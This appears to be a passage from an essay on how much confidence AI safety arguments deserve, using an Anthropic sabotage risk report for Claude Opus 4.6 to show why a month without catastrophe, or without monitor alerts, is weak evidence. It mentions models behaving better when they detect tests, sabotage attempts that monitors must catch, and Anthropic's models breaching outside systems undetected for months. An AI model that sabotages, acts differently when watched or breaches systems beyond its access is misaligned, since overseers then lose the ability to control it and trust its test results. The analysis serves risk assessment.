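Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in 10 million to the total risk, which is a hundred times the argument's figure. Making the calculation more precise would barely change the total, but a second argument that relied on different assumptions could reduce it a great deal.

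The obvious objection is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is faulty. A faulty argument can still have a true conclusion, and a critic can make any activity look dangerous by choosing a large enough number. The objection is fair for colliders, because most people would still think disaster very unlikely if the physics contained a mistake. It carries less weight for advanced AI, because many researchers think the risk would be substantial without working safeguards. If an argument depends on a safeguard that turns out not to work, the risk is the same as it was without the safeguard. Littlewood and Strigini took a related view in their retrospective, where they said they would put more emphasis on confidence in the claims themselves if they rewrote their 1993 paper.

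### What a developer's low rating rests on

In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It based this judgment on tests of the model's behavior, the model's limited ability to carry out harmful plans without being caught, and monitoring and other safeguards.

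The absence of catastrophes can have contributed almost nothing to that rating. Anthropic released the model in the same month, and one month without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of 36 catastrophes a year. Suppose the tests had left a 1% chance that the model was dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe every ten years. A month without one would lower that chance only to 0.99%. The longer record of earlier Claude models is relevant only to the extent that the new model resembles them, and a more capable model may differ in ways that affect the risk of catastrophe.

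An absence of smaller incidents can be stronger evidence than an absence of catastrophes, because a model with a strong tendency to sabotage should show it in minor ways first. But this holds only if someone would notice those incidents. Anthropic's models first breached outside systems in April 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until July. An assessor who took the lack of alerts in May as evidence of good behaviour would have been mistaken. The discovery weakens any part of a safety argument that relies on monitoring to catch early signs, but it doesn't refute the February rating, which concerned catastrophes.

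Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use, which is hard to achieve if a model can tell tests from real work and behaves better in tests. Even with realistic tests, observing no sabotage attempts in 1,000 opportunities would only limit the rate to 0.3% per opportunity. A million real opportunities could still produce 3,000 attempts. For the risk of catastrophe to be very low, monitors would have to stop nearly all of those attempts, or the model would have to be unable to turn one into a catastrophe, which becomes harder to rely on with each new generation of models.
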